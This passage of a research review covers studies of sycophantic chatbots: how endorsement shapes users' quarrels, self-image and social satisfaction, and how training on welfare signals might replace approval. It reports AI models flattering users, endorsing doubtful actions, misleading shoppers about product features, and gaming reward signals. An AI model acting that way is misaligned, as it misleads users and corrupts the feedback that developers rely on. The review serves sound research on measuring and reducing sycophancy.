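The first experiment also compared a warm, friendly style with a neutral, machine-like one. The style didn't affect how strongly people felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to make amends. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions" (Fortune (2026)). An assistant could therefore be friendly while disagreeing with a user. But validating feelings is different from being friendly, and no group was told that their anger was understandable without also hearing a judgment of their actions.

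In the second experiment, people rated advice more highly when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than advice they thought came from an AI. Endorsement had more effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective.

### Compared with what?

All three experiments compare endorsement with disapproval. They suggest that the student who shouted at her friend will feel less need to apologise if a chatbot tells her she was right than if it tells her she was wrong. But they can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more apologetic. Studies of validating feelings had the same weakness when they compared validation only with dismissal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

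A later preregistered experiment with 1,099 people did include a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a footnote. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who had talked to a neutral one. Cheng and Lee were among the researchers, so the result does not come from a rival group.

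The footnote gives no effect sizes. If the participants were split evenly between the two chatbots, the study would usually have detected a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, so a large effect on blame is unlikely. But the study measured blame and perspective, while Cheng and colleagues asked about being in the right and making amends. Someone can blame her friend as much as before and still become less willing to apologise.

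If neutral replies also seem approving, both groups in the later study felt endorsed, so the lack of a difference between them is less reassuring. But in another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people clearly noticed the difference between the two chatbots, and felt more recognised and more certain about what to do after talking to the sycophantic one. Most likely, much of the gap in the Science paper comes from the disapproving chatbot, which moved people away from their first view of the quarrel.

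An affirming assistant may only fail to help a user, rather than leave her worse off than before she asked. That would still matter, since an assistant that endorses her won't tell her she was wrong when she needs to hear it. To find out which happens, researchers would have to include people who think about their quarrel without talking to anyone, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for other decisions.

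It is also unclear who was right in the third experiment, because Cheng and colleagues asked for quarrels in which reasonable arguments could support either side. Some participants had probably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled them. An endorsement that made such a person less apologetic may have helped her. The first two experiments at least had an outside verdict, although it came only from Reddit.

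The ratings also don't measure behaviour. On making amends, people rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change aspects of themselves. Nobody checked whether they later rang the other person, or whether the two made up. The paper's title mentions dependence, but the evidence for it is that people said they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. After one conversation, this may just mean that they liked it.

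The experiments are still the most direct evidence on how endorsement affects relationships. The long-term studies of self-esteem found only a small effect on relationships and did not examine particular quarrels. An assistant that tells a user she was right can influence within minutes what she thinks she owes a friend, whatever the effect on her self-esteem.

### Opinions and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots also made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots influenced attitudes mainly by presenting facts for one side. Their validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not drive the change. An assistant that stopped complimenting users could therefore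 still mislead them through its choice of facts.

According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes, though versions that the researchers had made more sycophantic or more disagreeable sometimes did. Naveed and Fain's results were similar. They asked 200 people to discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and no version changed them significantly more often than another. People became more confident on average whichever version they talked to. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 4% of those with the ordinary one, but the evidence for a difference among the four versions was borderline.

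Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves as further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. By contrast, Reis and colleagues found that people rated themselves less flatteringly when they thought about partners who understood them. Perhaps people take being told they are right as evidence that they are superior, but don't take feeling understood that way. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments used different methods. If it is right, sycophantic chatbots encourage something closer to narcissism than to self-esteem.

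### Enjoyment, trust and feeling understood

The clearest benefits are in how people feel about the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. People rated the sycophantic version as more understanding and caring (an effect size of 0.54) and better at validating them and recognizing their strengths (0.73). It also gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next (0.39). It did no better at offering practical advice or new perspectives (0.07).

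People rated the chatbot's support rather than themselves, so the effect of 0.73 can't be compared with the smaller average effect of programmes that raise adults' self-esteem.

People also tend to prefer chatbots that affirm them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These participants tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

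In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary model. They also found it less respectful and trusted it less. In a separate test where users insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the extremely sycophantic one. The discussions were about policies with no correct answer, so the lower ratings don't mean that people prefer wrong answers. People may have disliked how the accuracy-first version phrased its disagreement.

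Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic chatbots scored no higher than the ordinary model for respect, satisfaction or trust. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may therefore gain little by making assistants more flattering than they already are, but they would risk lower ratings by making them much less flattering.

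Feeling understood by a chatbot may also affect how people approach their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 592 people to name someone they would normally turn to about a personal situation, then had them discuss the situation with a chatbot. After talking to the sycophantic version rather than the neutral one, people expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (an effect size of 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26).

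Both effects are small, and the researchers did not check whether people later talked to the person they had named. Feeling that one has talked enough could be a relief, particularly for someone who tends to go over a problem again and again. But if the student feels she has said all she needs to say about the quarrel, she may not call her friend, the only person she can make up with.

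## Weeks of conversation with an affirming chatbot

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice often come back, so the effects of affirmation could build up over many conversations or fade as users get used to it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the first experiment to follow people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot for weeks. Affirmation made people feel more understood by the chatbot but did not improve their emotional well-being. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to a neutral one.

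### Twelve conversations about doubtful decisions

The trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults, a sample that matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. People with a chatbot were assigned four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long, and 84% of them completed all 12.

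Participants chose from 16 discussion topics, which the researchers had written around things a person might be unwise to do, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Affirming replies are most likely to differ from neutral ones on such topics, and agreement could harm the user. Someone who uses an assistant mainly for recipes and spreadsheets would receive much less affirmation of this kind, so the trial may overstate the effects of everyday use.

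All three chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was already old when the researchers ran their experiments in early 2026. They instructed the affirming chatbot to agree with users and support their views. They gave the challenging chatbot a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

The neutral chatbot needed an extra step, because language models tend to affirm users even when not told to. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no guidance on whether to agree. A second request to a language model then removed any validating or affirming words. For example, if the first draft of a reply to the student began "It makes sense that you're hurt, and you were right to leave," the second step would cut that sentence and keep any questions or suggestions that followed.

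This provided the neutral comparison that the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked. But the second step removed validation of feelings as well as endorsement, so the trial can't show which of the two caused any effect. That step also made the neutral chatbot less affirming than the assistants most people use, so making an ordinary assistant more flattering would probably have a smaller effect than the trial suggests.

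### Feeling understood and asking for advice

From the start, people felt more understood by the affirming chatbot than by the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the affirming chatbot more helpful, felt better after talking to it and more strongly intended to follow its advice. The researchers found its advice more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other chatbots' advice.

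The table compares the affirming chatbot with the neutral one on the wider outcomes, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the affirming chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (could be zero) |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 (could be zero) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 (could be zero) |
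| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 (could be zero) |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (could be zero) |
| Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 |

By the end of the trial, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. It narrowed early and did not keep shrinking, so there is no sign that people were gradually turning away from their friends.

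The researchers estimated that feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of this effect, finding it helpful accounted for 48%, and feeling good accounted for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. The researchers didn't randomly vary any of the three, so the percentages are only suggestive. Greater certainty didn't help explain the effect, and people who used the affirming chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one.

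Feeling understood by the chatbot did not make people more intellectually humble, although Reis and colleagues found that feeling understood by a partner did. But they mostly used unresponsive partners as the comparison, whereas the neutral chatbot was not unkind.

### Self-image

The paper's main results, including the trial's four main outcomes, contain no self-esteem score, so the trial can't show whether three weeks of affirmation makes people think better of themselves overall. For the closest measure, people compared themselves with the average person, and the affirming chatbot made little or no difference to their answers. Judging from the reported p-value, the true effect probably lies between about −0.05 and 0.17.

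Rathje and colleagues had found that people rated themselves further above average after brief conversations about politics with sycophantic chatbots. An increase seen right after such a conversation may not last for weeks. In the longer trial, the effect was a little larger when people compared themselves with specific people in their lives, but chance could explain it (p = 0.08).

This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that affirming chatbots make users feel superior, but it says less about self-esteem.

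### Satisfaction with other people

People who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The researchers had planned to measure this but treated it as exploratory, so this result needs replication more than the main outcomes do.

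The figures also don't show whether anyone became less satisfied than before. They compare two groups that both talked to chatbots, so the affirming chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it. The people without a chatbot could have helped show which happened, but they answered only the first and last surveys, and the published comparison leaves them out.

Ibrahim and colleagues think an affirming chatbot sets a standard that friends then fail to meet. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the affirming group this gap was only 0.13 points. Once the researchers controlled for the gap, the remaining difference in social satisfaction was no longer significant. However, someone unhappy with her friends for another reason may also say they understand her less, which would produce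 the same pattern.

The chatbot may also have encouraged people to blame others for their conflicts, but the researchers found no sign of this after a single conversation. The affirming group didn't spend less time with other people, so if the effect is real, they had about as much company as before but enjoyed it a little less. The affirming chatbot's effects weren't concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities.

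### Emotional well-being in longer trials

Emotional well-being did not differ between users of the affirming chatbot and users of the other two. This fits the results of other large trials, although none of them varied affirmation itself.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. At the strongest setting, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and took a personal interest in the user. At the weakest, it was cold and formal. They controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern of activity that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations in chosen amounts.

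OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab together ran a 28-day trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or through one of two voices. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people had only one conversation, but the researchers questioned them again two to three weeks later.

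| Trial | People and length | What varied | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks | Affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | No difference between the chatbots |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship; topic; memory | Emotional health 0.00, social health 0.04 (could be zero) |
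| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 28 days | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; topic | Slightly less loneliness with either voice than with text |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults, one 20-minute conversation | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Slightly lower after advice (−0.09), no clear difference weeks later (−0.02) |

Kirk and colleagues report the most precise result. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into one score for emotional health. Compared with a distant chatbot, a relationship-seeking one plausibly changed this score by between −0.05 and 0.05 standard deviations. A month of friendliness therefore did almost nothing for the average person's emotional health, though this doesn't rule out larger effects on a few people.

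The ChatGPT trial's closest test of affirmation compared two voices, one instructed to be emotionally engaging and the other to be more distant and professional. After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, users of both voices were slightly less lonely than users of text, by about the same amount, so the engaging manner seems not to have reduced loneliness further.

By the end of that trial, participants had become a little less lonely and socialised a little less. Fang and colleagues caution that no group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been the most likely to leave.

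People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The loneliness may have come first, since someone who is becoming lonelier has more reason to keep talking to a chatbot.

### Talking about one's own problems

Three of these trials also varied the topic. Kirk and colleagues had some people discuss personal and emotional matters and others British politics. After a month, the first group's emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. In another trial, people who discussed assigned personal topics with ChatGPT were slightly lonelier after four weeks than those who talked about whatever they liked, though they were also less dependent on it. In the third, people who had asked GPT-4o for personal advice felt slightly worse straight afterwards than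 people who had chatted about hobbies.

These differences are tiny and may not reflect harm. Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with a separate sample who talked to the chatbot only once. By the end of the month, people who had daily conversations about politics had better emotional health than that sample, while people who had daily emotional conversations did not. The researchers suggest that those who discussed their feelings missed out on a benefit. But they did not randomly assign people to the two samples, so the comparison is weak.

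Three quarters of people who discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. They felt better than people who had not followed it, but so did people who had followed advice about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

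An exploratory analysis of the same conversations found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more. But the researchers didn't vary flattery, and their overall measure of sycophancy wasn't linked to how often people followed advice. If flattery does make advice more persuasive, whether it helps or harms a student would depend on whether the chatbot tells her to ring her friend or end the friendship.

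### Whether the appeal lasts

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had grown to like the distant chatbots more. The small lift in mood after each conversation also faded.

Yet people became more attached. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month, most steeply with the relationship-seeking chatbots, although much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant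 one.

In the same trial, people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants instead felt a little more understood over time, especially by the affirming chatbot. Perhaps jokes and invented experiences become stale, while support for the user's own view of a new problem does not. This is a guess, because the trials also used different models, topics and questions.

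If it is right, people could keep liking affirmation after friendliness has lost its appeal. The best-known evidence that people prefer affirmation comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which was too short to test this. Most participants chose to continue with the affirming chatbot, but they had talked to each of the three chatbots for only three turns. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice, and some who enjoyed the affirming one might have come to value objectivity more after a month.

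### Chatbots that remember the user

The chatbots in the affirmation trial had no memory of earlier conversations. Many assistants now have this memory, which could make their affirmation more personal and convincing. For example, a chatbot that remembers the student's last three quarrels could tell her that she always stands up for herself.

So far, memory seems to have weak effects by itself. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their chatbots access to earlier conversations. Participants noticed, and saw these chatbots as slightly more like a friend, but memory had no effect on participants' emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and some had neither. How close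 people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them, although this information affected how they sought advice and what they disclosed.

During a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. The change was sensible, but it means users of an ordinary product may encounter a problem that participants in the main trial did not.

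None of these trials combined memory with deliberate affirmation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made most models more likely to agree inappropriately, so memory may matter mainly by making an assistant more sycophantic. Researchers would miss that effect if they fixed the level of affirmation or discouraged it in all groups.

### Users who say affirmation gave them confidence

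Some people who have talked to chatbots for months or years describe benefits that the trials did not find. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 users of AI companions. One said that opening up to an AI had made them more confident and "more hungry" for company in general, but couldn't tell whether this came from the AI's "raw affirmation" or from working through psychological problems with it. Another had used a chatbot daily for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after realising they could manage alone.

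For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people who were in romantic relationships with chatbots. They recruited the participants, mostly young women, through a Chinese social media site. One woman had left a violent partner and had thought about suicide. She said the chatbot's understanding and guidance had made her confident, and that she had learned to stay calm when customers complained at work. Another said its feedback "boosts my confidence and bravery" and that she no longer needed to rely on men or friends.

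That second woman was also one of eight who admitted they had become less motivated to spend time with friends and family. Her experience might count as a success on a self-esteem questionnaire and a loss on one about her social life. Both results could be accurate, and she might not mind the loss.

Other accounts were worse. A woman whose therapist had suggested she talk to an AI said she had become more selfish and got upset when friends disagreed with her. Her partner, friends and therapist had noticed a change for the worse. The therapist then advised her not to rely on the AI too much, but she said she could not accept being told she might also be at fault.

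Pang and colleagues explain these differences by proposing that a chatbot amplifies whatever a user brings to it, so people who are recovering recover faster and people who are withdrawing withdraw further. This is plausible for a chatbot that mostly agrees. But the researchers inferred who was recovering and who was withdrawing from interviews held after the relationship had begun. That makes the theory hard to prove wrong, because anyone who improved can be counted as already improving. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's outlook before they started using the chatbot and predict who would benefit.

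Interviews can reveal effects that nobody thought to measure, including slow changes that a three-week trial would miss. They can't show that affirmation caused those changes, as Eom and Renner acknowledge about their own study. The woman who left a violent partner might have recovered without a chatbot. Both teams also recruited from online communities devoted to AI companions, and Pang and colleagues accepted only people whose relationship with a chatbot was ongoing, which excluded anyone who had given up on a chatbot because it made them miserable.

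Diaries depend less on memory than later interviews do, because people write them soon after each conversation. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected two weeks of diaries from 24 people who often used chatbots for emotional support, and then interviewed them. Twenty-two described feeling better during or after conversations. But people tend to open a chatbot when they feel bad, and bad moods often lift by themselves. Half of the participants also worried about sycophancy, addiction or isolation, so people can enjoy a chatbot's support without trusting it completely.

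The findings from the interviews and the trials may both be correct. The average effect can be zero when a few people gain a great deal and others get worse, and the affirmation trial didn't measure the kind of confidence that these users describe. Researchers could test the users' claim by assigning shy or recently bereaved people to chatbots that differ only in how much they affirm users, following them for several months, and asking both them and their friends what has changed.

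### Chatbots designed for therapy

The most favourable evidence for chatbots comes from those built to deliver CBT. Volpato and colleagues cite research by Linardon and colleagues (2024) showing that rule-based CBT chatbots, which follow a fixed script to take users through the therapy's exercises, improve clinical outcomes. According to Luettgau and colleagues, researchers have not yet agreed on how effective chatbots designed for mental health support are in the long term.

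A successful trial of a CBT chatbot shows that software can help people with depression or anxiety, but it isn't evidence that affirmation helps them. If the chatbot agreed with everything a patient believed, it would undermine the treatment. Encouragement might still help by keeping people from giving up. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same exercises and varying only how warmly the chatbot responds to their efforts.

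Users often find the scripted chatbots rigid and generic. In the interview studies that Volpato and colleagues review, people preferred general-purpose assistants to older mental health software because the assistants seemed far more responsive, but they complained that the assistants could not lead a course of therapy. Someone who switches from a scripted chatbot to ChatGPT may therefore feel better understood but lose the exercises that were helping her.

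## Training an assistant for users' welfare instead of their approval

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found the affirming chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, but their emotional well-being was no better and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Training on the helpfulness ratings would have favoured the affirming version. A welfare-based training target is a signal meant to track whether users end up better off, whatever they thought of the answer. Several signals could serve as this target, but all are harder to collect than a thumbs-up, and a model could learn to raise any of them without helping the user, which researchers call gaming.

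### Five possible signals

In approval-based training, a reward model learns from people's choices between two answers. Developers could keep this procedure but change what decides which answer wins.

| Signal | How it enters training | What it would reward | How a model could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mood or state self-esteem after a chat | Users fill in a short questionnaire, and the answer with the higher score wins | Comfort and praise | Flatter users and avoid anything upsetting |
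| Ratings with hindsight | People, or a model playing them, compare answers once they know the result | Advice that users don't regret | Favour choices whose bad results appear late |
| Measured results, such as learning, repaired quarrels or satisfaction with other people | A reward model learns to predict the result from the conversation | Whatever improves that result | Drill users for the test, or press them to apologise when they did nothing wrong |
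| Experts' criteria | Trained raters or a model mark each answer | Validating feelings without endorsing doubtful actions | Add stock phrases of sympathy and token disagreement |
| Written principles | A model picks the answer that fits the principles better | Honesty and respect for the user's choices, as the grader sees them | Sound principled to the grader |

Mood and state self-esteem are the easiest measures to collect and the least promising. They are so close to approval that training on them would probably produce the same flattery. Increases in state self-esteem can also fade within hours, and teenage girls who spent long evenings discussing problems with friends grew closer to them but became more depressed. A sharp fall in mood could still be a useful sign that a reply had humiliated someone.

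### Three replies to a weak draft

Suppose a student pastes in a weak draft of an essay and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant might give any of these replies:

- Flattering: "This is a brilliant essay. You're a born writer."
- Gentle: "Your opening is clear and the topic suits you. You might just check the spelling in the last paragraph."
- Critical: "Your opening is clear, but the next two paragraphs make the same point and neither has any evidence. Cut one and find a source for the other."

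The scores in this table are invented for illustration. Each is out of 10.

| Reply | Approval | State self-esteem | Quality of the next draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Gentle | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Critical | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Training on approval favours the gentle reply, training on state self-esteem favours the flattering one, and training on the next draft favours the critical one. Optimisation multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), which determines the size of the shift. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give any of the three replies and β is 1, training on approval makes it give the gentle reply about 67% of the time and the critical one 9%. Training on the next draft makes it give the critical reply 84% of the time.

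A developer could also combine approval with the quality of the next draft. If the draft's quality has weight w, between 0 and 1, and approval has weight 1 − w, the gentle reply scores 8 − 3w and the critical reply scores 6 + w. The critical reply scores higher only if w is more than one half. Data about essays can't determine the right weight, so someone has to choose it.

The assistant could game even the quality of the next draft by rewriting the essay itself, which might earn a 9 while the student learned nothing. A better measure would be the quality of an essay she later writes on a new topic without help, but the developer would have to wait for it and persuade her to share it.

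### Ratings with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a way to train on ratings that people give once they know how things turned out. The benefit of advice depends on what the user does with it. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess the result, and the advice itself can make that guess too hopeful:

immediate rating ≈ the benefit the user expects, given what she now believes

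hindsight rating ≈ the benefit of what happens after she acts

An assistant can raise the immediate rating by giving the user false hopes, but this doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because by then she has found out that the hopes were false.

Waiting for real results is slow, and giving people bad advice just to see what happens would be wrong, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. One language model plays a customer who talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulation then reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one. The chatbot is then trained on these choices in the usual way. The simulation's predictions can be wrong, but the chatbot's replies don't influence them, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for making a product sound better than it is.

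The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three kinds of advice: shopping, restaurants and online courses. When they trained small models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit to customers fell. In one example, a customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

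They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who shopped in ten invented scenarios. They scored the benefit to each person as −1 for a product that lacked what the person needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
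| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so a developer who relied on a thumbs-up button could not have told which one was misleading its customers.

This is the best evidence that a different signal can produce a more useful assistant, but shopping is an easy case. The customers had a specific requirement and learned within minutes whether the product met it. A user who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice never learns what would have happened if she had apologised, and she may defend her decision because she has already made it. To simulate the result, a model would have to predict the friend's reaction from the user's account alone. Liang and colleagues accept that their method may need to change for problems that unfold over a long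 time.

The method also had little effect on general sycophancy. On a standard test, the original model had a sycophancy score of 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, while training with hindsight lowered it to 0.667. The researchers trained that model only on shopping, so any improvement elsewhere is encouraging, but a drop of about 0.02 would not make much difference to someone asking about a quarrel.

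### The cost of measuring results

Measuring what happens to real users avoids the need for a simulation but takes many people. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an assistant improves some result by d standard deviations. The usual formula for the number of users needed per version is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. The formula gives about 390 users per version for d = 0.2, about 1,570 for d = 0.1, and about 6,300 for d = 0.05. Many of the effects of affirmation in the trials were below 0.2.

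Only 39% of the people who joined the 28-day ChatGPT trial finished it. At that rate, a developer would have to recruit about 1,000 people per version for 390 to finish.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can find 1,000 volunteers, but the larger problem is that each experiment provides little information for training. An experiment takes weeks to compare two whole versions of an assistant, whereas training requires thousands of comparisons between individual replies. A reward model could in principle learn from single users' results, but these are very noisy. Suppose two versions differed by 0.2 standard deviations, and developers compared one user of each and labelled the happier user's version as better. 44% of their labels would be wrong.

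Measures of how users fare, such as their learning or satisfaction with friends a month later, may be more useful for testing an assistant than for training it. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's A/B test missed the sycophancy because it used much the same signal as part of the training. A developer who tested on a different signal from the one used in training would be more likely to notice this kind of fault. The test would also stay more trustworthy if the model had never been trained on it.

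No single measure is enough, even for testing an assistant. If an affirming chatbot makes friends seem disappointing by comparison, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspect, a developer could raise users' satisfaction with their friends by making the chatbot less pleasant to talk to. That might make it less helpful, so the developer would also have to measure whether it solved users' problems.

### Criteria that separate feelings from actions

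Experts can judge a reply as soon as the assistant writes it. A psychologist could raise a reply's score for acknowledging that the student is upset and lower it for telling her she was right to shout at her friend. Research on feeling understood supports this approach, although few experiments have separated validating people's feelings from endorsing their actions.

Existing measures of sycophancy often fail to distinguish it from showing that one is listening. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a model to rewrite people's replies with H.E.A.R., a method for showing that one is listening to another point of view. A common measure of "social sycophancy" then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. Some of this was inevitable, because the model had been told to begin by showing that it had listened. But a developer who used such a measure as a penalty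 would train the assistant to stop showing that it has listened.

Training criteria therefore need at least two separate scores, one for how the reply treats the user's feelings and one for whether it endorses something it shouldn't. The wording of the criteria also matters. When researchers at Meta had a model write criteria for "supportiveness", those criteria rewarded agreement with users' views.

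Experts are too expensive to rate millions of replies, so a language model would probably apply their criteria. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested how well four models rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. The models put the levels in the same order as people did, but their scores were higher or lower than people's. Yu and Rau recommend checking the scores against human ratings or using several models. If a model scored too leniently, some flattery would go unpenalized, and the assistant would learn to flatter users to that degree.

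### What developers aim for and what they train on

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published aims for their models that go beyond winning users' approval. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), described models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. It also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

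Two of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec come close to users' welfare. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone a reply affects. Users can ask the model to take their side, but it should not do so merely because it thinks that is what they want to hear.

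The new Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond to facts she has overlooked or a chance to think again, such as whether she might regret sending an angry email. This resembles hindsight ratings, except that the model itself has to predict the regret. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, approves of most of the changes but objects that OpenAI dropped passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were only matters of style.

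OpenAI has revealed less about how it trains models to meet these aims. It is exploring new training methods and plans to share the results later. It admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. After the April 2025 update, it promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch and to take more care with personal advice, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. A reference in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions a reward signal aimed at sycophancy. Such a signal penalises one known fault, which is a narrower aim than making users better off.

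Anthropic has described its training signal for personal advice in more detail. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Shen and colleagues took a random sample of a million conversations with Claude and narrowed it to about 639,000, each from a different user. Automated tools classed about 38,000 of these, or 6%, as requests for guidance on what to do in the user's own life. Another model classed Claude's behavior as sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

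People challenged Claude's replies in 21% of conversations about relationships, against an average of 15% on other topics. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people challenged it and 9% of those where they didn't. The researchers used these patterns to write artificial conversations in which a user criticises Claude's first answer or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave.

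This is training on written principles, and it seems to have helped. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other topics.

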